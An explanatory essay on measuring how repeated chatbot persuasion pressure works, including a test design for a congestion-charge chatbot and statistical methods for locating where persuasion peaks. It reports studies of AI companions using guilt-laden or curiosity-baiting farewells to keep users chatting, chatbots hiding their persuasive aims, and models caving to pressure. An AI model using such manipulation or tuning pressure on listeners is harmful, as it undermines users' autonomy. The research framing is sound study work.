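In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested repeated persuasion over three sessions, held at the start of the study, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that tried to move them towards the right answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

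The conversations raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third. Rani and colleagues suggest that the persuasive effect may have grown over time, but their other figures point to a simpler explanation. The last column below combines the changes in unaided accuracy with the gains from the conversations.

| Session | Accuracy before the conversation, compared with week 0 | Gain from the conversation | Accuracy after it, compared with week 0 |
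|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | – | +22.4 | – |
| Week 2 | +3.4 | +15.3 | −3.7 |
| Week 4 | −6.8 | +26.1 | −3.1 |

People ended up about equally accurate each time they talked to the chatbot. The gain was largest in week 4 because they were less accurate beforehand. A score that measures change can rise or fall with the starting point even when the persuader's influence stays the same, which is a reason to report listeners' final positions as well as how much they changed.

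People showed no sign that they had grown tired of the chatbot or stopped listening to it. When their first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But each session covered new items, so the chatbot never tried to persuade anyone of the same claim twice. It was also arguing for the truth, to people who wanted to get the answer right. People might respond differently to a campaigner who returns every fortnight with the same request.

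The study did find another kind of harm. When participants judged new items alone after the conversation, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this decline came from failing to spot fake items. Rani and colleagues think that people may have come to depend on the chatbot or been tired at the end of a session. Accuracy before the conversation fell by less, and that fall could be due to chance.

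Everyone in the study had all three sessions, so the number of sessions was not randomised. No comparison group judged the week 4 items without earlier conversations, so the decline could also reflect harder items or fading effort. The final analysis included only 67 of the 105 people who began, because 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. People who had tired of the chatbot may well have been among those lost.

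Costello and colleagues asked people whether they had already heard many arguments against their conspiracy theory, or discussed it with people who disagreed. The chatbot weakened belief about as much among those who had as among those who had not. It weakened belief less among people who thought the earlier arguments were weak. These results suggest that earlier failed attempts at persuasion don't necessarily make the next one useless, but the study included only people who still believed their theory, so it left out anyone the earlier arguments had convinced.

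### Pressing harder

In the Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, more frequent manipulative cues did not consistently go with more influence. But cue frequency is a poor guide to the effect of pressure, because a model may use guilt or urgency when a listener resists. The listeners who faced the most pressure would then be the hardest to persuade, and pressure could look useless or harmful even if it had made them easier to persuade.

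Costello and colleagues randomised some features related to pressure. In one version, they told the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them, but still gave it the relevant facts and counterarguments. In another, they presented the conversation as a debate, and in a third, they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from the standard version, adjusted (95% interval) |
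|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | – |
| Told to inform | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Aim disclosed | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |

Removing the instruction to persuade did not detectably reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness, so the pressure in the standard conversation may have added little beyond the facts. However, the intervals are wide enough that the pressure could have moderately helped or hurt persuasion, and none of these versions made the chatbot insist or repeat a demand.

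The disclosure result seems to conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that a warning reduced persuasion by 6.8 points. But their warning also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, which is a better reason for distrust than an announcement that it is trying to change your mind. The subject may also explain the difference, since people who defend a theory of their own probably expect an argument.

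Forceful wording did not explain the AI's lead in the expert trials. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI used fewer words that express complete certainty or add emphasis than the human persuaders did, and that it also hedged less. Adjusting for all three kinds of wording did not reduce its advantage. The trials did not assign wording at random, so they don't show whether making the same AI more emphatic would change how persuasive it is.

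Moore and colleagues rated how strongly each message appealed to logic, emotion or authority. Messages that relied on the speaker's authority or credibility were associated with less persuasion, both in a group of 32 people and in 750 conversations from an earlier study. Among the 84 people they grouped by how their views changed, emotional appeals were more common in the group whose views moved a long way. These are correlations too. GPT-5 chose its appeals while reading the listener's replies, so it may have claimed authority mainly when someone doubted it.

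Pressure can also come from the number of persuaders. Sasaki and Inaba cite a 2009 experiment by Fujiwara, Kobayashi and Kitamura in which adding persuaders on one side made participants feel more alienated and made them less likely to be persuaded. They also cite work by Kantharaju and colleagues suggesting that several virtual characters can persuade better than one, especially when the user watches them persuade each other. In Sasaki and Inaba's own experiment, adding a second chatbot that accepted the advice did not produce a clearly larger change in attitude than the persuader alone. People may resist when they are outnumbered but respond well to seeing someone else make up their mind, so a tester who adds a second chatbot has to decide whether it will join the persuader or be seen weighing the advice.

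## Designing a test that varies the pressure

To find where extra pressure stops helping, a tester has to give randomly chosen listeners different amounts of it and keep the rest of the conversation the same. The steps below describe such a test for a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge. All figures about the chatbot are invented.

### Defining a push and separating repetition from new arguments

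The tester first defines one unit of pressure, here called a push, precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would count the same number of pushes. A push might be one message of 40 to 60 words that contains one argument for the charge and one request to support it. If a message with two arguments also counted as one push, listeners in the ten-push group could hear anywhere from ten to twenty arguments.

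The tester can then separate the effect of repetition from that of new content by crossing five doses (0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 pushes) with two versions of the content. In one version the chatbot repeats the same argument, and in the other it makes a new one each time. The versions are identical at 0 and 1 push, so the test needs eight groups of listeners instead of ten. Comparing 3 pushes with 10 in each version then narrows down the cause of any decline in persuasion.

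| From 3 to 10 pushes, same argument | From 3 to 10 pushes, new arguments | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect falls | Effect rises | Listeners tire of hearing the same reason |
| Effect falls | Effect falls | Listeners dislike the repeated requests |
| Effect rises | Effect rises | Any turning point lies beyond 3 pushes, and perhaps beyond 10 |

If the effect falls in both versions, the later arguments may have been weaker. To rule this out, the tester asks a separate group of people to rate the arguments, keeps ten of similar strength and shuffles their order for each listener. The argument the chatbot repeats should also be chosen at random from those ten, because always using the strongest would make repetition look more effective than it is.

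A chatbot that sends identical text ten times will seem broken, so the tester can reword the argument each time while keeping the reason the same. However, Schumann and colleagues' research on pen advertisements suggests that rewording can itself delay wear-out.

A model may also soften its pushes or add new arguments. The tester can prevent this by writing the pushes in advance and letting the model write only a sentence that links each one to the listener's last message. Someone can then check every claim before a listener sees it. But a scripted persuader can't answer objections properly, so its effect is probably smaller than that of a model writing freely. Adding a group that talks to an unscripted model would measure the difference.

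### Keeping the conversations equally long

A conversation with ten pushes normally takes longer than one with three, and length alone can affect the result. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, an extra five-turn chat with no persuasion in it increased the change in attitude. Every conversation should therefore have as many turns as the highest dose has pushes, with neutral turns making up the difference. If the highest dose is ten, a listener who gets three pushes also gets seven neutral turns.

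A neutral turn is safest when it covers an unrelated subject, such as pets. A question about how the listener travels to work would sound more natural, but it might lead them to reconsider the charge without hearing any argument.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) pressured seven language models to change their answers to exam-style questions. They also included a neutral condition, in which the user only asked the model to double-check its answer, up to three times, without proposing an alternative. Depending on the model, this alone changed a correct answer in 0 to 21% of conversations. Without the neutral condition, a tester would have attributed those changes to pressure.

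The position of the pushes matters too. If the three-push group hears all its pushes first, seven turns of small talk separate the last push from the final question, while the ten-push group answers right after its last push. If the pushes always come last, the three-push group has more time to warm to the chatbot beforehand. The tester can place the pushes at random, so that no number of pushes is always paired with the same arrangement.

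Random placement doesn't remove the difference in spacing, because ten pushes in ten turns leave no gaps. To find out whether close spacing makes the pressure backfire, the tester can add a group that receives ten pushes spread over twenty turns and compare it with a group that receives ten pushes in a row during a twenty-turn conversation.

### Assigning the dose at random

Each listener goes through the same sequence:

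1. They give consent and rate their agreement with the charge.
2. They have two neutral opening turns.
3. Software assigns a dose and a version of the content at random.
4. They have the main conversation.
5. They rate their agreement again, then answer questions about the chatbot.
6. They learn the purpose of the study.
7. Some weeks later, they answer a follow-up.

The two opening turns come before random assignment so that people who dislike chatting to a machine can leave before the groups differ. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to experiments on the internet, recommends an opening phase like this and a record of everyone who arrives. Otherwise, online participants may decide whether to take part after seeing their treatment.

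Randomising supporters and opponents of the charge separately gives each dose group the same mix of the two. This matters because repetition made So and Song's climate messages work better among people who already agreed and worse among those who didn't, so an uneven mix could look like an effect of dose.

The groups needn't be the same size. In their first experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues planned for 400 people in the standard conversation and 200 in each variant, because they compared every variant with the standard one. In a dose test, the zero-push group is the control. If a tester compares *k* groups with one control group and cares equally about each comparison, the most precise split makes the control group √*k* times as large as each of the others, or about 2.6 times when *k* is seven. More even groups work better if the tester mainly wants to compare the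 doses with one another.

The highest dose has to lie beyond the expected peak. In the invented curve at the start, listeners ended up less favourable than the control group only at 14 pushes, so a test that stopped at 10 would have shown wear-out but no boomerang. If the largest dose works best, the test does not show a turning point. A small pilot can help set the range. The tester tries 10 and 15 pushes on a few dozen people and checks whether they feel more pressured and start asking the chatbot to stop. This pilot would be far too small to measure the persuasive effect.

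### Why conversation length can't replace a random dose

People who are resisting the argument may leave early, so analysing conversations that ended naturally, such as those in the *Science* trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, is not a reliable substitute for a test that varies the pressure.

Suppose half the listeners are open-minded. They shift by 10 points in the first three turns and stay for all ten. The other half don't shift, and they leave after three turns. The ten-turn conversations show a gain of 10 points and the three-turn ones show none, although nothing after the third turn persuaded anyone.

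People who stay in a long conversation aren't always interested in it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies that the researchers had seen in popular apps. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

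| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Says the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person clearly said they still wanted to leave, and in about four in ten, the person gave a polite, softened reply. The hint kept people talking by making them curious. With the other replies, anger seemed to account for some of the extra messages, though participants reported it only afterwards. A message count would have included all of this as engagement.

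### Listeners who quit

Quitting can distort the results even when the dose is random. Suppose that 30% of the listeners assigned ten pushes quit, and that the pushes moved these people 4 points away from supporting the charge. The other 70% moved 9 points towards it. Without any pushes, both kinds of listener would have given the same average answer as the control group. The true average effect is then

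0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−4) = 6.3 − 1.2 = 5.1 points

Suppose six pushes produce a 9-point effect and nobody quits, while ten pushes produce a 9-point effect among the people who stay, but others quit. A tester who analyses only the people who stayed will report 9 points for both and miss the wear-out.

The best way to keep people in the study when they want to quit the conversation is to give them a button that ends the chat and takes them straight to the final questions. The tester then analyses their answers with those of the group they were first assigned to. The result is the effect of assigning people to ten pushes, even though some leave before the last one, as people also do with a real persuader.

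Some participants will quit anyway. The first experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) had 766 participants. Of these, 32 dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with 3 from an unrelated conversation and none from a group that read a list of information. The researchers replaced each missing answer with the person's starting answer. In the invented case, assuming the control group's answers don't change, this method gives 0.7 × 9, or 6.3 points, which is closer to the truth than 9 but still too high. By the same calculation, the quitters would have to average −21 points for the overall effect to be zero.

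The researchers also calculated Lee bounds, the method that Hackenburg and colleagues used to allow for uneven dropout. These work well when few people leave. With 30% missing from one group and nobody from the other, the tester would have to remove the highest 30% of the control group's final answers, then repeat the calculation with the lowest 30% removed instead. If final answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 27 points, the effect among people who would always stay could be anywhere from about −4 to +22 points, a range too wide to be of much use.

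Even moderate dropout leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 91 of 840 people left after random assignment. For one of the main comparisons, the bounds that allow for dropout ran from 0.05 to 0.43, which excludes zero, but the 95% interval that also allows for chance ran from −0.28 to 0.76. The researchers could not narrow the bounds with demographic details, because 86 of the 91 withdrew through Prolific, which then hides that information. A tester should therefore ask for age, politics and starting attitude directly, before assigning the dose.

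It also helps to log when each person leaves. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of persuasion by voice, 254 of 870 people dropped out. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, but with a *p*-value of 0.064 this is weak evidence that the rates were equal. However, the logs show that 107 of the 254 never opened the application and another 92 opened it without having a conversation, so most left before the persuader could have annoyed them.

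### When to ask for opinions

The tester can ask for the listener's opinion after every turn or only before and after the conversation. Asking after every turn, as Moore and colleagues did, shows when each person's opinion shifts and whether it shifts back. But repeated questions remind people that someone is measuring their opinion, and may also make their answers more stable, which would hide a reversal.

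The average curve doesn't require frequent questions. If each dose group answers once at the end, the groups together show the average opinion after 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 pushes. Extra questions are useful mainly for seeing how individuals change.

To find out whether the questions themselves alter the result, the tester can randomise them as well. Within each dose group, half the listeners answer after every turn and half answer only before and after. The question should follow neutral turns as well as pushes, because otherwise the ten-push group would answer more often than the three-push group. Each half needs its own zero-push group on the same schedule. The results might look like this:

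| Pushes | Effect when asked only before and after | Effect when asked after every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +7 | +7 |
| 10 | +3 | +6 |

Here the frequent questions make no difference at 3 pushes but add 3 points at 10, so the tester should take the curve from the listeners who answered only before and after. This check needs a large sample. If a test compares one dose with zero and splits people evenly by how often they answer, the margin of error for the extra questions' effect on persuasion is twice that for the persuasive effect itself.

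A less disruptive version interrupts each listener only once, at a randomly chosen turn, to ask their opinion. Averaging across listeners still shows how opinion changes during the conversation, though not how any one person's opinion changes. If the dose is the number of sessions, the questions can come at the end of each session, without interrupting the conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of more than 30,000 turns of persuasive conversation between people and AI systems, includes such measures for every session.

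A tester should also check whether the wording and timing of the question affect the result. Costello and colleagues had people rate their belief before describing the evidence for it in one version, and left that evidence out of the statement people rated in another. The chatbot reduced belief in both, so its effect did not depend on people giving up one detail of their theory. A tester should keep the chatbot's arguments out of the question about the congestion charge, because a listener who accepts that the charge would reduce traffic may still oppose it.

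### Grading how hard a message presses

To vary forcefulness instead of the number of pushes, the tester needs messages that differ in pressure and little else. Basta and colleagues wrote most of theirs from a template in which the user told the model that its answer was wrong, added one clause and asked it to change the answer. Only the clause varied, and it contained no facts or reasoning about the question.

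Four raters, who did not know how the study would use the statements, then scored how much pressure each one put on the recipient.

| Type of pressure | Mildest statement | Rating | Most forceful statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The user disagrees | 2.25 | The answer is unacceptable | 6.00 |
| Other people's views | Several people think otherwise | 3.25 | Everyone agrees the model is wrong | 6.50 |
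| Cited source | A textbook discusses this | 3.50 | The standard textbook settles it | 6.50 |
| Authority | The user works in the field | 4.00 | The user is a recognised authority | 6.50 |

The raters' agreement was 0.966 on a measure called the intraclass correlation, where 1 means that they gave identical scores. This figure describes the reliability of the four raters' average. The implied reliability of a single rater is

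0.966 / (4 − 3 × 0.966) ≈ 0.88

which is still high. The statements were short and ranged from mild to blunt, which makes agreement easier. Raters who score whole chatbot messages, with reasons and pleasantries mixed in, will probably agree less, so a tester has to measure agreement again on the actual messages.

Basta and colleagues sorted the statements of each type into three levels of strength. The levels don't match across types, because the mildest claims of authority (4.00 and 5.00) scored about as high as the middle and upper levels of disagreement. A tester who compares different types of pressure should therefore use the ratings rather than the levels. Listeners in the trial still need to report whether they felt pressured, because blind raters only observe the pressure.

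Many persuaders press harder as they go on, which makes the effect of forcefulness impossible to separate from the effect of the number of attempts. Basta and colleagues therefore ran two sets of conversations, one in which the pressure rose over three turns and another in which the model received a single challenge at one level of strength.

In the single challenges, greater force made concessions clearly more likely for only one of the seven models. Greater force made concessions less likely for two versions of GPT-6 Luna, although these models conceded so rarely that some of the detailed estimates are unreliable. In the conversations with rising pressure, the chance that a model would concede, if it hadn't already, was nearly always highest at the first challenge. The later challenges were not necessarily weak, because they were used only in cases where the model had already resisted the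 earlier ones.

Models are a poor guide to how people react to forceful wording, but the same two-part design works with people. The tester can give every listener six persuasive messages and randomly assign each listener to one of five groups. Three groups hear mild, moderate or strong wording throughout. The fourth hears the wording grow stronger, and the fifth hears the fourth group's messages in reverse order. If the last two groups hold different views at the end, the order of the messages matters as well as their average force.

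### Outcomes that may turn before attitudes do

Agreement with the charge can keep rising after other outcomes have started to worsen, so a tester should measure at least four of those outcomes.

| Outcome | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | The rating items for reactance, together with anger |
| Trust | Warmth towards the chatbot, perceived manipulation, willingness to take its advice on another subject |
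| Quitting | The turn at which a listener asks it to stop, ends the chat or leaves the study |
| Later behaviour | Opting out of future messages, refusing another conversation, signing or donating weeks later |

In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, listeners who learned of the chatbot's aim and instructions still moved 6.3 points towards the policy it argued for. Compared with listeners who saw only an AI label, they felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale and rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a 7-point scale. Repeated pressure might also reduce trust while still shifting attitudes, but nobody has tested that.

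De Freitas and colleagues found a similar conflict in a later experiment. The manipulative replies that kept people chatting also made them more likely to say they would abandon the app and criticise it to others. Needy or coercive wording did the most harm. The researchers measured only intentions, so they don't know how many people would have left. A follow-up could measure behaviour by inviting listeners to a second, unpaid conversation and comparing how many in each dose group accept.

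The questions about agreement should come first, because answering four questions about manipulation may lead a listener to rate the charge lower. But with this order, the tester can show only that a loss of trust and a change in attitude occurred at the same level of pressure, not that the loss of trust caused the change.

### Consent, debriefing and stopping rules

Participants have to know roughly what they are agreeing to, but an exact description can change the result, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure did. The tester can tell all participants, including the control group, that they may talk to an AI, that it may try to change their opinion more than once, and that they can stop at any time. The results then apply to people who have had a general warning, and because every group gets the same warning, it can't explain differences between doses.

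Moore and colleagues told people beforehand that the subject might be contentious, let them stop whenever they wanted and revealed afterwards that their partner was a language model. After a trial of heavy pressure, the tester should also explain why the requests were repeated, give the main arguments on the other side and correct anything false. If listeners can withdraw their data at this point, the tester should report how many did so in each group, because those who were pushed most often may be the most likely to withdraw.

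Debriefing also interferes with the follow-up. People who know that the pressure was an experiment may discount it, in which case their answers a month later will understate how long the effect would last outside a study. Delaying the debriefing for a month would give a more accurate measurement, but it would leave people misled for longer. Before the trial starts, an ethics committee should decide whether that is acceptable.

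Payment can also undermine the right to leave. *The Online Laboratory* suggests keeping people in a study by making it costly to drop out. In a test designed to annoy participants, this would mean paying them to put up with pressure. It would be better to pay them the full fee even if they end the chat early, and a small bonus for answering the final questions.

The rules for stopping a conversation need to be set before the test starts. If a listener asks the chatbot to stop, it stops pushing and the final questions appear. Agreement is harder to handle. Basta and colleagues ended each conversation as soon as the model gave in, which works for counting concessions. In a dose test, the same rule would give the most easily persuaded people the fewest pushes. The tester can have the chatbot keep pushing after a listener agrees, or switch to neutral turns and describe the treatment as "up to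 ten pushes". Switching is kinder and closer to what a sensible persuader would do, but it can't show what happens when someone keeps pressing a person who has already agreed.

The whole trial needs a limit too. Before it starts, the tester can set a rate of complaints or visible distress at which an independent person closes a dose group. The tester can also reduce risk by opening the highest doses only after the lower ones have caused no problems. Each later wave should include some listeners at the lower doses, because otherwise a change in the news could look like an effect of dose. Stopping early because the persuasive effect has become significant is a mistake, since repeated checks make a chance result more likely.

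Publishing the results also carries a risk. Hackenburg and colleagues released their data but withheld nearly all the transcripts from the expert trials, partly because transcripts labeled with their effect on the listener could help someone train a more persuasive model. Publishing the point at which pressure starts to backfire could similarly help a manipulator decide when to stop.

### Choosing doses for the decision at hand

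The right amount of pressure to test depends on how someone will use the result. A company deciding how often its assistant may recommend an upgrade should test the numbers of recommendations customers would receive in practice, so it has little reason to test fifteen. It should give trust and cancellations as much weight as sales.

A risk assessment has to estimate what a capable and determined user could achieve, so it needs to find the peak effect. On the invented curve, an assessor who tested only 2 pushes, or only 10, would report 5 points instead of 9. Comparing two models at a single number of pushes can be just as misleading, because one may be most persuasive after 3 pushes and the other after 8.

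A persuader that adapts to each listener could do better than the peak of the average curve. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of listener:

| Pushes | Impatient listeners | Patient listeners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| 6 | +6 | +12 | +9 |
| 10 | 0 | +10 | +5 |

The best fixed dose is 6 pushes, which gives 9 points. A persuader that could tell impatient listeners from patient ones would stop after 2 pushes with the impatient and 6 with the patient, for an average of 11 points. To test whether a model can do this, the assessor can add a group in which the model decides when to stop, up to the highest dose in the trial. The number of pushes within that group isn't random, so the assessor can't use it to estimate the effect of dose. But listeners are assigned to the group at random, so comparing it with the control group measures the effect of adaptive persuasion.

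The same curve matters for rules that limit the number of pushes. If a persuader would otherwise stop after six pushes, a limit of two would reduce its effect from 9 points to 5, and a limit of six would change nothing. But if a persuader would otherwise push ten times, a limit of six would raise its effect from 5 points to 9.

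## Estimating where the effect peaks and where it reverses

A limit of six pushes makes sense only if the effect peaks near six. A trial gives one average for each tested dose, with some chance error, so researchers have to infer what happens between doses. They usually fit a quadratic curve, which can show a peak even when the effect never falls.

### Fitting a curve to the doses

The invented effects for the congestion charge all lie on one curve, where *d* is the number of pushes:

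effect = 3*d* − 0.25*d*²

For example, 2 pushes give 6 − 1 = 5 points, and 14 pushes give 42 − 49 = −7 points.

The 3 is the curve's starting slope, in points per push. The 0.25 determines how quickly the slope falls. After *d* pushes the slope is 3 − 0.5*d*, so every push lowers it by half a point. The first full push adds 2.75 points, the second adds 2.25 and the sixth adds 0.25, while the seventh subtracts 0.25.

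The effect peaks where its slope is zero. Solving 3 − 0.5*d* = 0 gives a turning point of 6 pushes, where the effect is 18 − 9 = 9 points. The effect returns to zero when 0.25*d*² equals 3*d*, which gives a break-even dose of 12 pushes.

With real listeners, the tester has to estimate the two coefficients, here called *g* and *h*, by adding the dose to the usual regression:

final score = *a* + *b* × starting score + *g* × *d* − *h* × *d*²

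The turning point is then *g*/(2*h*) and the break-even dose is *g*/*h*, so a quadratic always puts the break-even dose at twice the turning point. Real persuasion needn't follow this rule. In the earlier example of understanding and tedium, the effect peaked at 3 hearings and reached zero at about 12. If a tester stops at 10 pushes and uses a fitted quadratic to estimate a break-even dose of 12, that estimate comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

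Assuming a quadratic also makes the turning point look more certain than it is. Suppose the trial has 200 people at each of the five doses (0, 2, 6, 10 and 14), and listeners' answers typically differ from the regression's predictions by 15 points (the residual standard deviation). If the averages match the invented ones, the 95% interval for the turning point runs from 5.6 to 6.4 pushes. Without the quadratic, the tester could say only that the peak lies between 2 and 10 pushes.

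### A significant squared term without a peak

A statistically significant squared term shows only that the curve bends, which also happens when an effect has diminishing returns but never falls. Many researchers nevertheless conclude that an effect peaks if this term is significant and the estimated turning point falls inside the tested range.

Suppose the true effect is 4 ln(1 + *d*), which rises for ever, and the tester tries 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pushes. This is a realistic shape, since persuasion in the expert trials by Hackenburg and colleagues rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. The quadratic that best fits these six effects by least squares is

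0.93 + 1.495*d* − 0.0533*d*²

| Pushes | True effect | Fitted quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| 14 (not tested) | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| 16 | 11.3 | 11.2 |

The fitted curve peaks at 1.495/(2 × 0.0533), or about 14 pushes, which is inside the tested range. It accounts for 97% of the variation among the six effects, so a good fit doesn't show that the peak is real. With 200 people per group and a residual standard deviation of 15, the squared term would typically be about 2.9 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant. The tester would then report a turning point at 14 pushes, even though 16 work better.

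The error arises because the slope of a quadratic changes by the same amount with every push. The first push raises the true effect by 2.8 points, but between 8 and 16 pushes the effect rises by only about 0.3 points per push. A quadratic that curves enough to fit the early flattening must keep curving at the same rate, so it eventually slopes downward.

The same thing can happen with real data. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalysed a survey in which 188 workers rated how much they used AI and their supervisors rated their creativity. The original paper found a significant squared term and reported that creativity peaked at a moderate level of AI use. But 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the 7-point scale for AI use, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% were near the top. When Simonsohn removed the workers near the bottom but kept all the heavy users,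 the decline at the top disappeared.

Kostyshak (2017) explains in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* that a fitted curve follows the data most closely where there are most people. In a randomised test of pressure, the tester can assign enough people to the high doses to reduce noise there, but a quadratic may still be the wrong shape for the true curve.

### Testing the slope at both ends

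Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test that still uses the quadratic. For a curve that rises and then falls, the tester follows these steps:

1. Fit the quadratic and choose the range of doses to test, usually the lowest to the highest in the trial.
2. Calculate the slope at each end. On the curve above, the slopes are *g* − 2*h* × lowest dose and *g* − 2*h* × highest dose.
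3. Test whether the slope at the low end is above zero and the slope at the high end is below zero, each with a one-sided 5% test.
4. Conclude that there is a peak only if both tests succeed. The weaker result gives the *p*-value for the whole test.

On the invented curve, the slope is +3 at zero pushes and −4 at 14, and both would be clearly significant with 200 people per group.

The same calculation gives a Fieller interval for the turning point. This interval contains every dose at which the fitted slope is not significantly different from zero. The two one-sided 5% tests are both significant exactly when the 90% Fieller interval lies inside the tested range. If the curve's bend isn't significant at the same level, the interval is unbounded, which correctly shows that the peak can't be located from the data.

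Many programs instead use the delta method, which puts the same margin on each side of the estimated turning point. In their 2007 working paper, Lind and Mehlum warn that this is reliable only in large samples. They compared the two methods on 232 observations from 29 countries, testing the theory that inequality first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. The estimated peak was 8.60 on a logarithmic scale of income. The 90% interval ran from 7.44 to 9.58 with the Fieller method and from 7.73 to 9.47 with the delta method.

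That example also shows why the slope at the high end needs a separate test. The evidence for a decline was much weaker than the evidence for a bend. The squared term was 2.89 standard errors from zero, but the slope among the richest countries was only 1.85 standard errors below zero (*p* = 0.033).

This test can mislead because it still assumes a quadratic, or another curve that the tester has chosen in advance. For the logarithmic effect above, the best-fitting quadratic has a slope of −0.21 points per push at 16 pushes. With 200 people per group, the test would wrongly find a peak in about 17% of trials, rather than the intended maximum of 5%. With 2,500 per group, that would rise to about 80%, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong curve's slope.

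### Fitting two separate lines

The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn's two-lines test, which he published as *Two Lines* in 2018, doesn't assume a quadratic. It compares the average slope at low doses with the average slope at high doses. The documentation for *twolines*, a program that runs the test, describes these steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to all the answers and find its highest point inside the tested range.
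2. Use that point to set a breakpoint between low and high doses.
3. Fit one straight line below the breakpoint and another above it.
4. Report a peak if the first line rises, the second falls and both slopes are significant.

The program sets the breakpoint using what Simonsohn calls the Robin Hood procedure, which moves it away from the highest point to strengthen the weaker line while weakening the stronger one. This makes a true peak easier to detect.

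The two lines needn't meet, because each estimates the average slope over its own range and so doesn't have to match the true curve. Forcing them to meet would let the data on one side affect the slope on the other, and Simonsohn's *Two-lines* (2017) warns that this can produce many false peaks.

A line fitted to the invented effects at 0, 2 and 6 pushes rises by 1.4 points per push, and a line fitted to those at 10 and 14 pushes falls by 3 points per push. For the logarithmic effect, the second line would rise wherever the tester put the breakpoint, so a larger sample would make a false peak less likely. In the survey about AI and creativity, the test found no significant decline (*p* = 0.81).

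Yair Heller found a case in which the first version of the test reported a false peak about 20% of the time, because answers varied more on one side of the breakpoint than on the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which don't assume equal variation everywhere. A test of pressure could easily have the same problem, since ten pushes may persuade some people and infuriate others. Testers should therefore use robust standard errors too.

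Simonsohn's evidence for the two-lines test comes from simulations, and Dean Eckles, commenting on *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017), pointed out that there was no mathematical proof. *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood* (Ganz, 2022) presents a later method that compares three models, which allow no turning points, exactly one, or several. In a different set of more than 200,000 simulated datasets, this method produced fewer false findings than the two-lines test and was better at detecting real peaks. Using the two methods together improved the results further.

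With only five doses, the second line may depend on two or three averages. The test also can't show that a curve has only one peak, because an effect that falls and then partly recovers can still have a downward average slope. Testers shouldn't move the breakpoint by hand until a decline appears. *Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models* (2014) explains that trying many breakpoints and keeping the best-fitting one leads testers to find bends too often when the true relationship is a straight line.

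### Curves that can level off or fall

A more flexible curve can rise, level off or fall, depending on the data. Andrew Gelman uses one in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025). The study had reported that companies produced most patents at intermediate levels of competition, and Gelman objected that its quadratic had to turn down somewhere. He replaced it with a hinge, which is two straight lines joined by a smooth bend:

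effect = *a* + *b*₀(*d* − *x*₀) + (*b*₁ − *b*₀) × *δ* × ln(1 + e^((*d* − *x*₀)/*δ*))

*x*₀ is the dose where the two lines would cross, and *a* is the effect at that crossing. The slope is *b*₀ well below *x*₀, where the last term is close to zero, and *b*₁ well above it. A smaller *δ* makes the bend sharper. If *b*₁ is positive but smaller than *b*₀, the effect has diminishing returns. If *b*₁ is negative, the effect falls past the bend.

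Gelman's method produced 4,000 plausible sets of values for the curve, and *b*₁ was negative in all of them. So the original paper was right about the decline in patents, though he thought its quadratic showed this partly by luck. The position of the bend was much less certain, with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 1.05 on the competition scale, wider than the data's range of about 0.85 to 1.0. A trial of repeated pressure could likewise show clearly that the effect falls without locating the turning point precisely.

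The hinge needs more doses than the quadratic. It has four values to estimate even after the tester fixes *δ*, so a trial with five doses can barely check whether it fits. Gelman chose *δ* himself because his data couldn't determine it, and the fitting sometimes worked badly with other values. More flexible curves, such as splines, which join several short curves, also depend on a setting the tester chooses. Simonsohn points out that one amount of smoothing may show a peak while another doesn't. A tester should choose the amount in advance and show how the result changes with other amounts.

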